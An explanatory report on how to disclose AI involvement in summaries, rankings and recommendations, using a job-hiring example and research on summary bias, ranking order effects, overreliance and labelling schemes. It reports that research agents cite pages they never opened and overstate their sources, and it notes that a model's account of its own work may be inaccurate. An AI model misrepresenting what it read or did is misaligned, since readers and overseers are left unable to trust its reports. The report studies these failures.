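# Disclosing AI involvement in summaries, rankings and recommendations

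## What is there to disclose when AI shapes a judgment rather than an image?

AI disclosure means telling people that an AI system helped make something they see, receive or are subject to. The best-known disclosure rules deal with synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that a computer has generated or altered. But AI also does a lot of work that produces judgments. It summarizes long documents, ranks job applicants, recommends a course of action, or drafts part of a report that an expert then signs. "AI involvement" covers any part AI played in such work, from transcribing an interview to reaching the conclusion. The involvement is "partial" where people did the rest.

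Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to label deepfakes. It also covers some published text, with an exemption for text that a person has reviewed. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* breaks the definition of a deepfake into three tests. The content must closely resemble its subject, the subject must exist or be something that plausibly could, and the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. When a faked photograph of an arrest carries a label, viewers learn most of what they want to know, which is that the picture is not evidence that the arrest took place.

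When AI ranks job applicants, the applicants and the ranking are both real, so there is no fake to disclose. A notice that AI produced the ranking leaves open whether the order is sound, who is accountable if it isn't, and which people or facts were left out.

Even for images, a label can tell people how someone made the content or warn them that it could mislead. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction between process and harm in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In their two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans, both kinds of label lowered belief in what the pictures implied. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label cut belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. Every picture was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. But some summaries and recommendations are right and others wrong, so a general fall in belief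 would also make people doubt the correct ones. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labeling news headlines "AI-generated" made both true and false ones seem less accurate, because readers assumed that AI had invented the whole story.

### One vacancy, 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. Software built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarises each CV, ranks the candidates and recommends whom to interview. A human recruiter looks over the result and approves it.

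The outcome of a hiring search can change before the software reads any CVs, because a person or a program must first turn the job advertisement into criteria. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems by Zhao and Wei (2026), describes a hypothetical search for a senior engineer. The employer would like multilingual experience and has not decided on a location. If the software makes either one a hard requirement without telling the employer, it excludes people the employer might have wanted. When the software reads the CVs, a scanning error or a rare job title can make a qualified person impossible to find. If a CV does not mention the right to work in the country, the software may assume the candidate lacks it. Zhao and Wei stress that early errors limit what later stages can recover, since even a perfect ranking leaves out candidates who never entered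 the pool. Their example illustrates system design and includes no data, but researchers have measured some of the later stages.

The summary is one such stage. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic CVs, changing only the applicant's name between versions of each CV. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences stayed largely the same. The fourth usually did too, but in a minority of cases its framing changed with the name. For one applicant to a chief executive's post, "the ability to direct staff" under one name became "staff management" under another, which reads as experience rather than potential.

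Nghiem and colleagues then asked two AI models to score the applicants out of ten. When the models saw only the fourth sentence, scores for the same CV differed by two points or more between names in 14% of cases with one model and 21% with the other. The figures were 5% and 8% when the models scored the CV itself, and about the same when they scored the whole four-sentence summary. No group of names scored consistently higher on the fourth sentence alone, so an audit comparing group averages would have found little wrong. The models were small and are now old, and no human recruiter took part, so the percentages may not apply to current products. For disclosure, it matters that the instability was greatest in the fourth sentence, because a recruiter who checks a summary's facts against the CV would find them correct and could still have taken in a verdict that depended on the name.

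A ranking can also depend on the order in which the software read the CVs, which recruiters are unlikely to ask about. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four openly downloadable models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. They had built the CVs by adding or removing qualifications, so they knew which CV in any pair was stronger. All four models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four CVs, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last.

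The same cut-off score can mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues asked each model for a score out of 100 and for a decision to shortlist or reject, then worked out which cut-off best reproduced the model's own decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switches between these models but keeps its cut-off at 60 changes its hiring standard. The result also depends on whether the model is asked for a score or a decision. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the CV every time they asked for a yes or no. A cut-off of 60 would therefore typically reject an applicant whom the same model would shortlist if asked for a decision.

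*Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that an employer's system may reject an application that falls below a set threshold before any recruiter can review it. In that case, the recruiter signs a list that already excludes some of the 200.

AI can still change the result at the last step, the recruiter's own decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied people choosing candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the 528 participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or neutral AI. With biased recommendations, they chose the candidates the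 AI favoured up to 90% of the time, a figure cited in a later paper, *BiasLab* (2026). Wilson and colleagues also report that under some conditions the bias swayed even people who thought the recommendations were poor.

An employer may sincerely say that "a recruiter decides" and be wrong, because it has not noticed how little the recruiter adds. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many were probably making some hiring decisions by software alone. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, these employers generally thought their tools supported a human decision, but the evidence pointed to no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common the practice is.

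### Who needs to know, and what for

The recruiter is a user, someone who sees the AI output directly and decides what to do with it. Telling her that AI was involved is pointless, since she opened the program herself. She needs help deciding how far to rely on each particular recommendation. This is hard in hiring because the employer seldom finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

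Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to judge a recommendation when nobody can check it against a right answer. They give the model the same choice repeatedly, then reword it or swap the order of the options, then add realistic detail, and finally move to broader or related situations. If the preference flips under repetition or reordering, the recommendation gets the lowest grade and provides no basis for reliance. If it survives the first two tests but flips when detail is added, it has conditional support. The reordering test is designed to detect order effects like those Roy and colleagues found. A recruiter who knew that candidates 9 and 10 swapped ranks whenever their files swapped order would have reason to read both CVs herself. A preference that passes all the tests is stable, but it may still be incorrect.

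A client is one step further from the AI, receiving a person's work that AI helped to produce, as a court does with a lawyer's brief or a customer with a consultant's report. In the hiring example, the client is the manager who gets the recruiter's shortlist and never opens the software. A disclosure that lets the client test the work has to be more precise than a general notice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention a case in which lawyers unknowingly filed a brief with six citations that a language model had made up. A note saying "AI found these cases and we have not looked them up" would have shown the judge what to check, while "AI helped with this brief" would have given only a vague reason for caution. Similarly, a hiring manager who learns that software removed some of the 200 applications, and on what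 criteria, can ask to see a few of those removed.

The affected person is the one the decision is about, here the applicant. Applicants typically see only an invitation or a rejection, not the ranking or the shortlist. Disclosure serves them if it lets them contest the decision. The ICO found that employers need to do better at telling candidates about automated decisions. If software misread an applicant's unusual job title, the applicant needs to know that software read the CV, what it recorded, and how to reach a person who can correct it. The model's accuracy figures are of little use to them. An employer can tell the recruiter and the manager about the AI's involvement and still leave the applicant uninformed.

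### Following advice and following it well

Trust is an attitude towards a source, while reliance means acting on its advice. A recruiter who distrusts an AI ranking may still follow it because she has only an afternoon to review 200 CVs. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI when they should.

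Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose a recruiter gets 100 recommendations on whether to interview someone, and 80 of them are right. She follows 76 of the right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | AI is right (80 cases) | AI is wrong (20 cases) |
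|---|---|---|
| Recruiter follows the advice | 76: appropriate reliance | 15: overreliance |
| Recruiter rejects the advice | 4: underreliance | 5: appropriate reliance |

Her underreliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Her overreliance rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. She decides correctly in 76 + 5 = 81 cases, one more than if she had accepted every recommendation unread.

A stern warning added to the software by the employer might lead the recruiter to follow 75 recommendations instead of 91. If those 75 are 60 right ones and the same 15 wrong ones as before, her overreliance rate is still 75%, her underreliance rate has risen to 25%, and she decides correctly in only 65 cases. She now follows right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. A colleague who follows 76 of the right recommendations and 5 of the wrong ones follows more of them, 81 in all, and decides correctly in 91 cases. The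 overall rate of following doesn't show who decides better, so a disclosure that only makes people warier may make their decisions worse.

The count also includes, as followers, people who would have reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter approach, used in 10 of the 22 studies, in which researchers record the person's own answer before showing the AI's, then look at the cases where the two differ. This works in a laboratory, but a recruiter who opens the ranked list before reading any CVs leaves no first answer to compare, and in real hiring the employer isn't told which 80 recommendations were right.

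These errors had names before the current generation of AI. Automation bias, one of the usual explanations for overreliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that Parasuraman and Riley described "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures in 1997. Algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, is the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is accurate, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. A bare notice of AI involvement could lead to either error, depending on whether the reader thinks of software as impartial or remembers the last time it made a mistake.

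Most of this research developed around systems that gave a single answer, such as a label or a yes or no. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that text from a language model can be partly right, and that people may accept one sentence and reject the next. The table has no cell for a recruiter who takes an applicant's job history from the summary but ignores its verdict and interviews the person anyway.

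## What should readers be told about an AI summary or ranking beyond the fact that AI made it?

The label "Made with AI" applies equally to careful and misleading summaries, and it doesn't explain why one applicant ranks 20th and another 21st. Although a recruiter can ignore a verdict in an AI summary, she can't account for facts the software left out. She also can't judge applicants who are ranked below the point where she stops reading.

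### How a summary changes what its reader learns

Suppose software cuts a 900-word CV to 50 words. One line reads "Covered for the warehouse manager for four months, supervising six staff." Another mentions a forklift licence.

The software has to select which facts to keep. If it keeps the applicant's supervisory experience but drops the forklift licence, every word of the summary may be correct, yet a recruiter who needs a forklift driver will pass the applicant over. It also has to compress what it keeps. "Supervised six warehouse staff" is shorter but omits that the job was temporary cover. Its wording also affects how the facts come across. "An experienced warehouse manager" makes four months sound like a career, while "has only covered for a manager" makes them sound like a shortcoming. A language model selects, compresses and frames all at once as it writes, and the reader gets no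 list of what it dropped. A recruiter taking her own notes makes similar choices, but she has at least seen the whole CV. These choices can determine who gets an interview, although Colorado's law on automated decisions excludes some tools that only summarise.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured framing and selection in summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. To measure framing, they had another model classify each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two classifications differed in 21.86% of cases. To measure selection, they split each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each third. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the beginning than to the middle. If a review opens with praise and ends with complaints,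 such a summary may contain mostly praise. The four models tested were small or already old, so the percentages are only a rough guide to current products.

A later version of the study tested how such changes affect readers. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. One summary of a headlamp review left out the reviewer's complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port. But MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers had looked for extreme reframing, such as negative reviews turned positive. The 32-point gap therefore shows how much badly distorted summaries can sway readers, and a typical summary probably sways them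 less.

The direction of the distortion also varies. In the reviews that Alessa and colleagues studied, the most common change was from positive to neutral. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI summaries of consumer reviews made products sound better than the reviews did, especially where shoppers had little other information. A shopper who knows only that AI wrote the summary doesn't know whether to adjust her opinion up or down. She would learn more from a line such as "based on 9 reviews, 4 of them negative".

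### Lost qualifications

Scientific summaries are useful for studying lost qualifications because papers usually state the population, dose or time span their conclusions apply to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three ways of broadening a finding: dropping a quantity, so that a result about certain patients reads as a result about all of them; changing past tense to present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

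One abstract in their sample reported that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at one of two doses for 26 weeks, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. A doctor reading that sentence would not learn the dose, the duration or that the comparison was with a placebo.

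Three of the models, ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek, produced broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Anthropic's Claude models stayed close to the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a digest that doctors read. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Some of the changes they counted are slight, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated", and all of the models are now old.

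Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. An employer or publisher that tells readers it instructed the AI to be accurate may therefore be giving them no real reassurance. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad scientific claims higher than both laypeople and experts did, which may be one cause of the overstatement.

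Newer systems still overstate what their sources support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. "Smoothing" means stating a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. Software collected passages from those documents for and against each conclusion, and a model scored the overstatement from 1 to 5. For every system on every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, meaning they were materially overstated. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. These scores are uncertain, because a person who rescored a sample of conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's verdicts of material overstatement.

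The same study found that, on one set of questions, OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A reader could not tell this from the list of citations. Luna worked mostly from search snippets a few hundred characters long, which seldom have room for a study's limitations. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone had as large an effect. These instructions were more specific than the request for accuracy that backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee, though the newer models may also explain the better result. It would be useful to print a line such as "20 sources cited, 4 read in full" above such a report.

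A system may even make the right judgment but leave it out of its prose. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but this was plain in only 8% of its ordinary answers, and the rest made the questions sound partly studied. All six leading systems tested had gaps of 30 to 90 percentage points between their judgments and their ordinary answers. When Zyskind assembled the answers in a fixed format from the model's own judgment and separate checks of the cited papers, plain statements rose to 95%. A CV summary could use fixed fields in the same way, because a line headed "Required but not found in the CV" is harder to miss than a qualification inside a sentence.

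### What tests of AI news answers add

Most people encounter AI summaries of other people's work in news, where mistakes have also drawn the most complaints. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

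Sourcing problems were the most common. They were significant in 31% of answers, typically because the cited page didn't support the claim. Accuracy problems were significant in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other assistants. The study didn't compare the answers with human summaries, and the journalists were judging how the assistants had used their employers' work. The assistants were also improving. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

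Some of the errors would be almost impossible for a reader to notice. A Spanish source suggested that the politician Jordan Bardella lacked "preparation", and ChatGPT changed this to a lack of "experience". Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Perplexity rewrote a union leader's remark about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and kept the quotation marks. Readers normally assume that words in quotation marks are the speaker's own, so they have little reason to check them.

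Tests from 2026 had more mixed results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated rules as current, or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. The American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines to test how they handled propaganda claims from China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

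Drawing one conclusion from many studies remains difficult even for recent models. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares AI conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question. Scores range from 0 to 1 and combine how much of the AI's conclusion is correct with how much of the review's conclusion it covers. In September 2026 the best of seven new models scored 0.411, compared with a best score of 0.337 when the test began.

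*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), however, cites earlier studies in which people preferred AI summaries to human ones and found fewer invented facts in them, though it questions whether those evaluations were sound. Both sets of findings could be right, because a summary can be pleasant to read and contain nothing invented, yet still turn a result about some patients into a result about all of them. So knowing which sources a summary covers, how old they are and what limits they stated helps its reader more than a general accuracy rate does.

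### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024, Apple's phones were using Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, to shorten news alerts. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded two errors on his blog. The software had turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", but Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. It had also shortened a New York Times alert about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", though no arrest had happened.

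Phones display a notification under the name of the app that sent it, so the false report about Mangione appeared to be the BBC's. Such mistakes can hurt the publisher. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Apple first promised an update to clarify when the text on screen was a summary, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 temporarily disables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for select apps, more* (2025). About two weeks later, in January 2025, it paused notification summaries for all news and entertainment apps. For other apps, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*, Apple put the summaries in italics, marked the feature as a test version and warned that it might make mistakes. Users could also switch the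 summaries off from the lock screen. When Apple restored summaries for news apps with iOS 26 later in 2025, it warned that summarising could change the meaning of a headline and advised users to verify the information.

The newer warning is more specific than "AI-generated" because it names the kind of error to expect, but it applies equally to every summary. Someone who glanced at "Netanyahu arrested" in italics would know that software had written it, but not whether the arrest had happened. Reading the original headline would have cleared this up. When the original text is only a few words long, showing it may be the most useful disclosure.

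### How a ranking decides who gets read

A ranking has fewer words than a summary, so its reader has less to question. To produce a ranking, someone chooses criteria, such as experience and skills, and decides how much each counts. Suppose applicant A scores 80 for experience and 60 for skills, and applicant B scores 65 and 78. If the criteria count equally, B leads by 71.5 to 70. If experience counts for 60% and skills for 40%, A leads by 72 to 70.2. Neither weighting is wrong, but a recruiter who sees only the order cannot tell that it depends on the weighting.

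If the recruiter has time to read only the top 20 of the 200 applications, the 21st goes unread even if it scored almost as high as the 20th. The software may also score the same CV differently on another day or when the files arrive in another order.

To see how much this matters, imagine having the software score every CV many times and taking averages. Let 14 applicants come out far ahead and everyone from 31st place down far behind. The 16 in between average from 75.0 down to 72.0, each 0.2 points below the last. In any single run, each score strays from its average at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points, meaning that about two-thirds of scores fall within 3 points of the average. The recruiter sees one run. These are the approximate chances that she reads a given CV:

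| Place by average score | Average score | Chance of being in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15th | 75.0 | 57% |
| 20th | 74.0 | 43% |
| 21st | 73.8 | 41% |
| 30th | 72.0 | 20% |

If the recruiter drew lots for the six places open to these 16 people, each would have a 37.5% chance, and the applicants on either side of the cut-off have close to that chance now. In a typical run, only about three of the six people with the best averages get a place, and people ranked 21st to 30th take the other three. The applicant in 21st place outscores the one in 20th in 48% of runs.

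Stating the criteria, the cut-off and the near-ties would change what the recruiter can do. If she knew the criteria and their weights, she could object that the job needs skills more than years of experience. She could see that the cut-off is at 20 because of her own timetable, not because the applicant in 21st place is unsuitable. If she knew from a note that places 15 to 30 were too close to separate, she might read ten more CVs. If she had no time for that, she could read the top 14 and six of the other 16, chosen at random or by comparing them on something the software did not score.

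An employer can find near-ties by scoring the applications several times in different orders. If the software makes the same mistake in every run, only someone who opens applications below the cut-off is likely to notice.

The order matters even within the top 20, because the recruiter opens the first CV knowing that the software rated it best, and people often follow AI recommendations, even biased ones. Since all 20 have already been selected, the software could show them in random order and reveal their ranks after she has made her own notes.

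### What Article 27 requires of online platforms

European law already requires some explanation of rankings. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms with recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, products or videos a user sees first. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform's terms and conditions must set out the "main parameters" of these systems in plain language. They must give at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and list any options for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the site that shows the ranked material.

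The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters. A platform doesn't have to list every parameter or publish exact weights. The largest platforms must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

These duties would not apply to the recruiter's list. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, which sets out the original proposal for the Act, defines dissemination to the public as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. An employer that ranks applications privately doesn't do that, unlike a job site that ranks vacancies for visitors. Even if Article 27 did apply, the employer could comply by stating once, in general terms, that its software considers experience and skills, which would not tell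 the recruiter that the candidates just above and below this list's cut-off were nearly tied.

An older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, dealt with those being ranked. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, legislators wrote its ranking rules purely to protect business users, such as a shop that sells through a marketplace and wants to know why it appears on page four. An applicant ranked 21st has a similar interest in knowing why.

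Little public data exists on how many people read Article 27 statements or change their settings because of them. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, called Article 27 some progress but doubted that it would produce meaningful transparency. One reason for doubt is that someone scrolling through a feed has to leave it and search the terms and conditions to find out why a post is there. The control for switching between ranking options is more promising because it is next to the ranking.

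### What to put beside each output

For both kinds of output, the useful facts concern the particular summary or list, and they fit in a few lines. For the vacancy with 200 applicants, they might look like this:

| Item | Summary of one CV | Ranking of 200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Sources covered | Whole CV read; cover letter not read | 196 applications scored; 4 files unreadable |
| Omissions | Forklift licence and two short jobs left out | 31 CVs silent on the right to work; treated as unknown |
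| Criteria | Facts chosen to match the advertised duties | Experience 60%, skills 40% |
| Cut-off | Limited to 50 words | First 20 read, for lack of time; places 15 to 30 too close to separate |
| Route to the originals | Each sentence linked to the line of the CV behind it | All 200 applications open from the list, including the unread ones |

The employer should fill in as much of the disclosure as possible from records of what the software did, such as which files it opened, because a model's description of its own work could contain the same kinds of errors as its summaries. A complete list of omissions would be nearly as long as the CV, so the omissions line should focus on facts relevant to the job's stated requirements.

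Links to the original sources help only readers who open them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A qualification that would change the reader's decision, such as "for four months" for the warehouse job, therefore belongs in the summary itself.

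## How can partial AI involvement be described?

A yes-or-no label groups together very different uses of AI, wherever the threshold is set. If an employer writes "AI used" on everything that involved AI, a recruiter's spell-checked note gets the same label as one that copies the software's assessment of each candidate. If the employer labels only text generated by a model, the spell-checked note goes unlabelled, but so does a note that restates the software's assessment in the recruiter's own words.

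Suppose that in the hiring example, the software recommended ten of the 200 applicants for interview. The recruiter read the top 20 summaries, opened three of the CVs and replaced one of the ten names with another from the 20. She sent the hiring manager this shortlist with a half-page note explaining the choice. She wrote every word of the note herself, but nine of the ten names on the shortlist came from the software.

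### Three-level labels in open-source projects

Anyone can propose changes to open-source software, and its maintainers, often volunteers, have to review them. Disclosing AI use warns maintainers that the sender may not fully understand the code. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions. Disclosure is compulsory in 48.8%, while 46.6% give no guidance on it and the rest make it optional.

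The policies disagree about what to disclose. Hora and colleagues counted 122 specific requirements, of which 46% were for a description of how the person used AI, 33% for the name of the tool and only 13% for the extent of use. A reviewer learns little from a tool's name, because the same tool can fix a typo or write the whole change. The Linux kernel project has stopped requiring model names in the messages that accompany changes, to avoid giving software companies free advertising.

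Some policies require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" use, and most of those leave the contributor to decide what that means. The Godot game engine project presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise, although its definition of "substantial" also includes complexity and risk. Length would be a poor threshold in hiring, where changing "languages welcome" to "languages required" in a single line could remove half the applicants. Other projects reject such measurements. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, quote one policy that compares AI to a keyboard and another that declines to ask for a ratio of AI lines to human lines.

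A few projects ask for one of three levels. Their definitions differ more than the shared number suggests:

| Project | Most AI | Middle | Least AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoClaw | AI wrote the code; the contributor reviewed and validated it | AI drafted it; the contributor made significant changes | The contributor led; AI gave suggestions or nothing |
| Kornia | An AI agent produced most of it | AI helped, for example with drafts or autocomplete | No AI |
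| SHAP | AI worked independently | AI carried out the user's directions | AI gave guidance and the user carried it out |

The shortlist is AI-generated under Kornia's definitions. Under PicoClaw's, it belongs in the first or second column, depending on whether replacing one name in ten is a significant change. The note is harder to place. PicoClaw's lowest level fits it but also covers work done without any AI, so the manager wouldn't learn where the nine names came from. Kornia's middle level would group the note with text written using autocomplete. SHAP's lowest level describes it best, since the software advised and the recruiter acted on the advice, though the label doesn't show how closely she examined it.

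Kornia admits in its policy that the boundary between "assisted" and "generated" is fuzzy and promises not to penalise anyone over it. This removes one reason for contributors to choose the milder label.

### The REAL rating

The non-profit organisation Real Good AI has proposed a finer scale. Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating*, modelled it on the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It is voluntary and covers text, images, audio, video and software. The hiring examples in the last column are an application of their definitions:

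| Level | Definition | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person did everything | The recruiter reads all the CVs and writes the list |
| 1, Automation | AI only tidied the work, as a spelling checker does | She spell-checks her note |
| 2, Brainstorming | AI supplied ideas, outlines or summaries; a person produced the final work | She reads AI summaries, then writes her own note |
| 3, Moderate AI | The work includes AI-generated parts that are not central and don't change its meaning | A chatbot lightly edits her note |
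| 4, Major AI | AI contributed as much as a co-author would, or substantially changed the meaning | AI drafts the reasons for each choice and she revises them |
| 5, Full AI | The work came entirely from prompts or was copied whole from a model, whatever editing followed | She forwards the software's list |

The work's creator answers yes-or-no questions for each medium, and the highest result becomes the overall rating. A video game with human-written code and Level 4 AI-generated music is therefore rated Level 4, and a player who sees only the number can't tell which part it refers to. Level 5 also applies to any product whose users interact directly with an AI model, which would include much recruitment software.

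The recruiter's note is at Level 2, and her shortlist is at Level 4 or 5, depending on how much weight the rater gives to the name she replaced. Goumiri and colleagues intend higher levels to signal greater risk of bias, error and loss of human control, but the levels do this poorly here. If the recruiter had chosen all ten people herself and then asked a chatbot to edit her note lightly for grammar and clarity, the note would rise to Level 3, even though the AI had no part in the choice. The scale measures how much AI contributed to the finished product, so AI that influenced the thinking beforehand gets a low rating. In one of the paper's own examples, a research team that uses AI summaries to narrow its topic and then does the remaining work itself gets Level 2, although the summaries helped determine what it studied.

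### Separate facets for separate questions

A label could report who wrote the words and who made the choice separately if one number can't capture both. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) divides AI involvement into six facets, each with its own scale. The first three make up a core version for everyday use, and the others are optional. An author can label a whole document, a section or a single paragraph.

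| Facet | Levels | Shortlist | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form: how did an existing text change? | F0 not at all; F1 spelling; F2 grammar; F3 local style; F4 overall structure | F0 | F0 |
| Generation: how did the text come about? | G0 human; G1 AI completion; G2 simple prompt; G3 detailed prompt; G4 conversation; G5 multi-step process | G5 | G0 |
| Evaluation: who reviewed it? | E0 nobody; E1 software only; E2 a person, in part; E3 a person, in full; E4 several stages or independent reviewers | E2 or E3 | E3 |
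| Intent: what was AI for? | I0 nothing or unspecified; I1 correcting language; I2 transforming text; I3 new text; I4 ideas or argument | I4 | I4 |
| Control: who directed the work? | C0 a person; C1 AI within narrow limits; C2 a person guiding AI; C3 mostly AI, with human approval; C4 a largely autonomous system | C3 | C0 or C3 |
| Traceability: can anyone reconstruct it? | T0 no; T1 informal notes; T2 some prompts; T3 full logs and drafts; T4 independently verifiable records | T3, if the employer keeps logs | T0 |

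On the three core facets, the note's code is F0, G0, E3, the same as for a note that a recruiter wrote after reading all 200 CVs unaided. Only the fourth facet, Intent, shows that AI supplied the substance. Xexéo includes the I4 level because AI may have shaped the ideas in a text even if a person rewrote every sentence.

The doubtful entries in the table show where the scheme fits a hiring decision badly. The recruiter fully reviewed the shortlist if that means the ten names and their summaries, but she never opened 197 of the CVs behind the ranking. She also controlled few of the choices described in the note, although she controlled every word of it. The scales measure how thoroughly someone reviews a text, so a recruiter can be rated E3 for carefully rereading a note without ever checking its facts.

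Few managers would learn to read a string of six codes, and Xexéo suggests templates that turn the codes into sentences. The shortlist's label might become "Software produced this list in several steps. A recruiter reviewed part of it and approved it. Full logs are available." *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a survey of computer scientists, uses a similar but simpler division. It describes human involvement by who contributed most, who took the initiative and how closely a person supervised the AI.

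### Visual disclosures for news readers

A picture could carry the same information with less reading. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, asked ten designers and interface experts for ways to show readers how journalists and AI had shared the work on a news article. The sessions produced 69 ideas, and the researchers built four of them:

- a short text naming the AI model and describing what it and the journalist did
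- a "role" timeline, with icons of a person and a robot showing who did each part
- a "task" timeline of five stages, with a sparkle wherever AI took part and details that appeared when the reader hovered over an icon
- a chatbot with a menu of questions about the article's production

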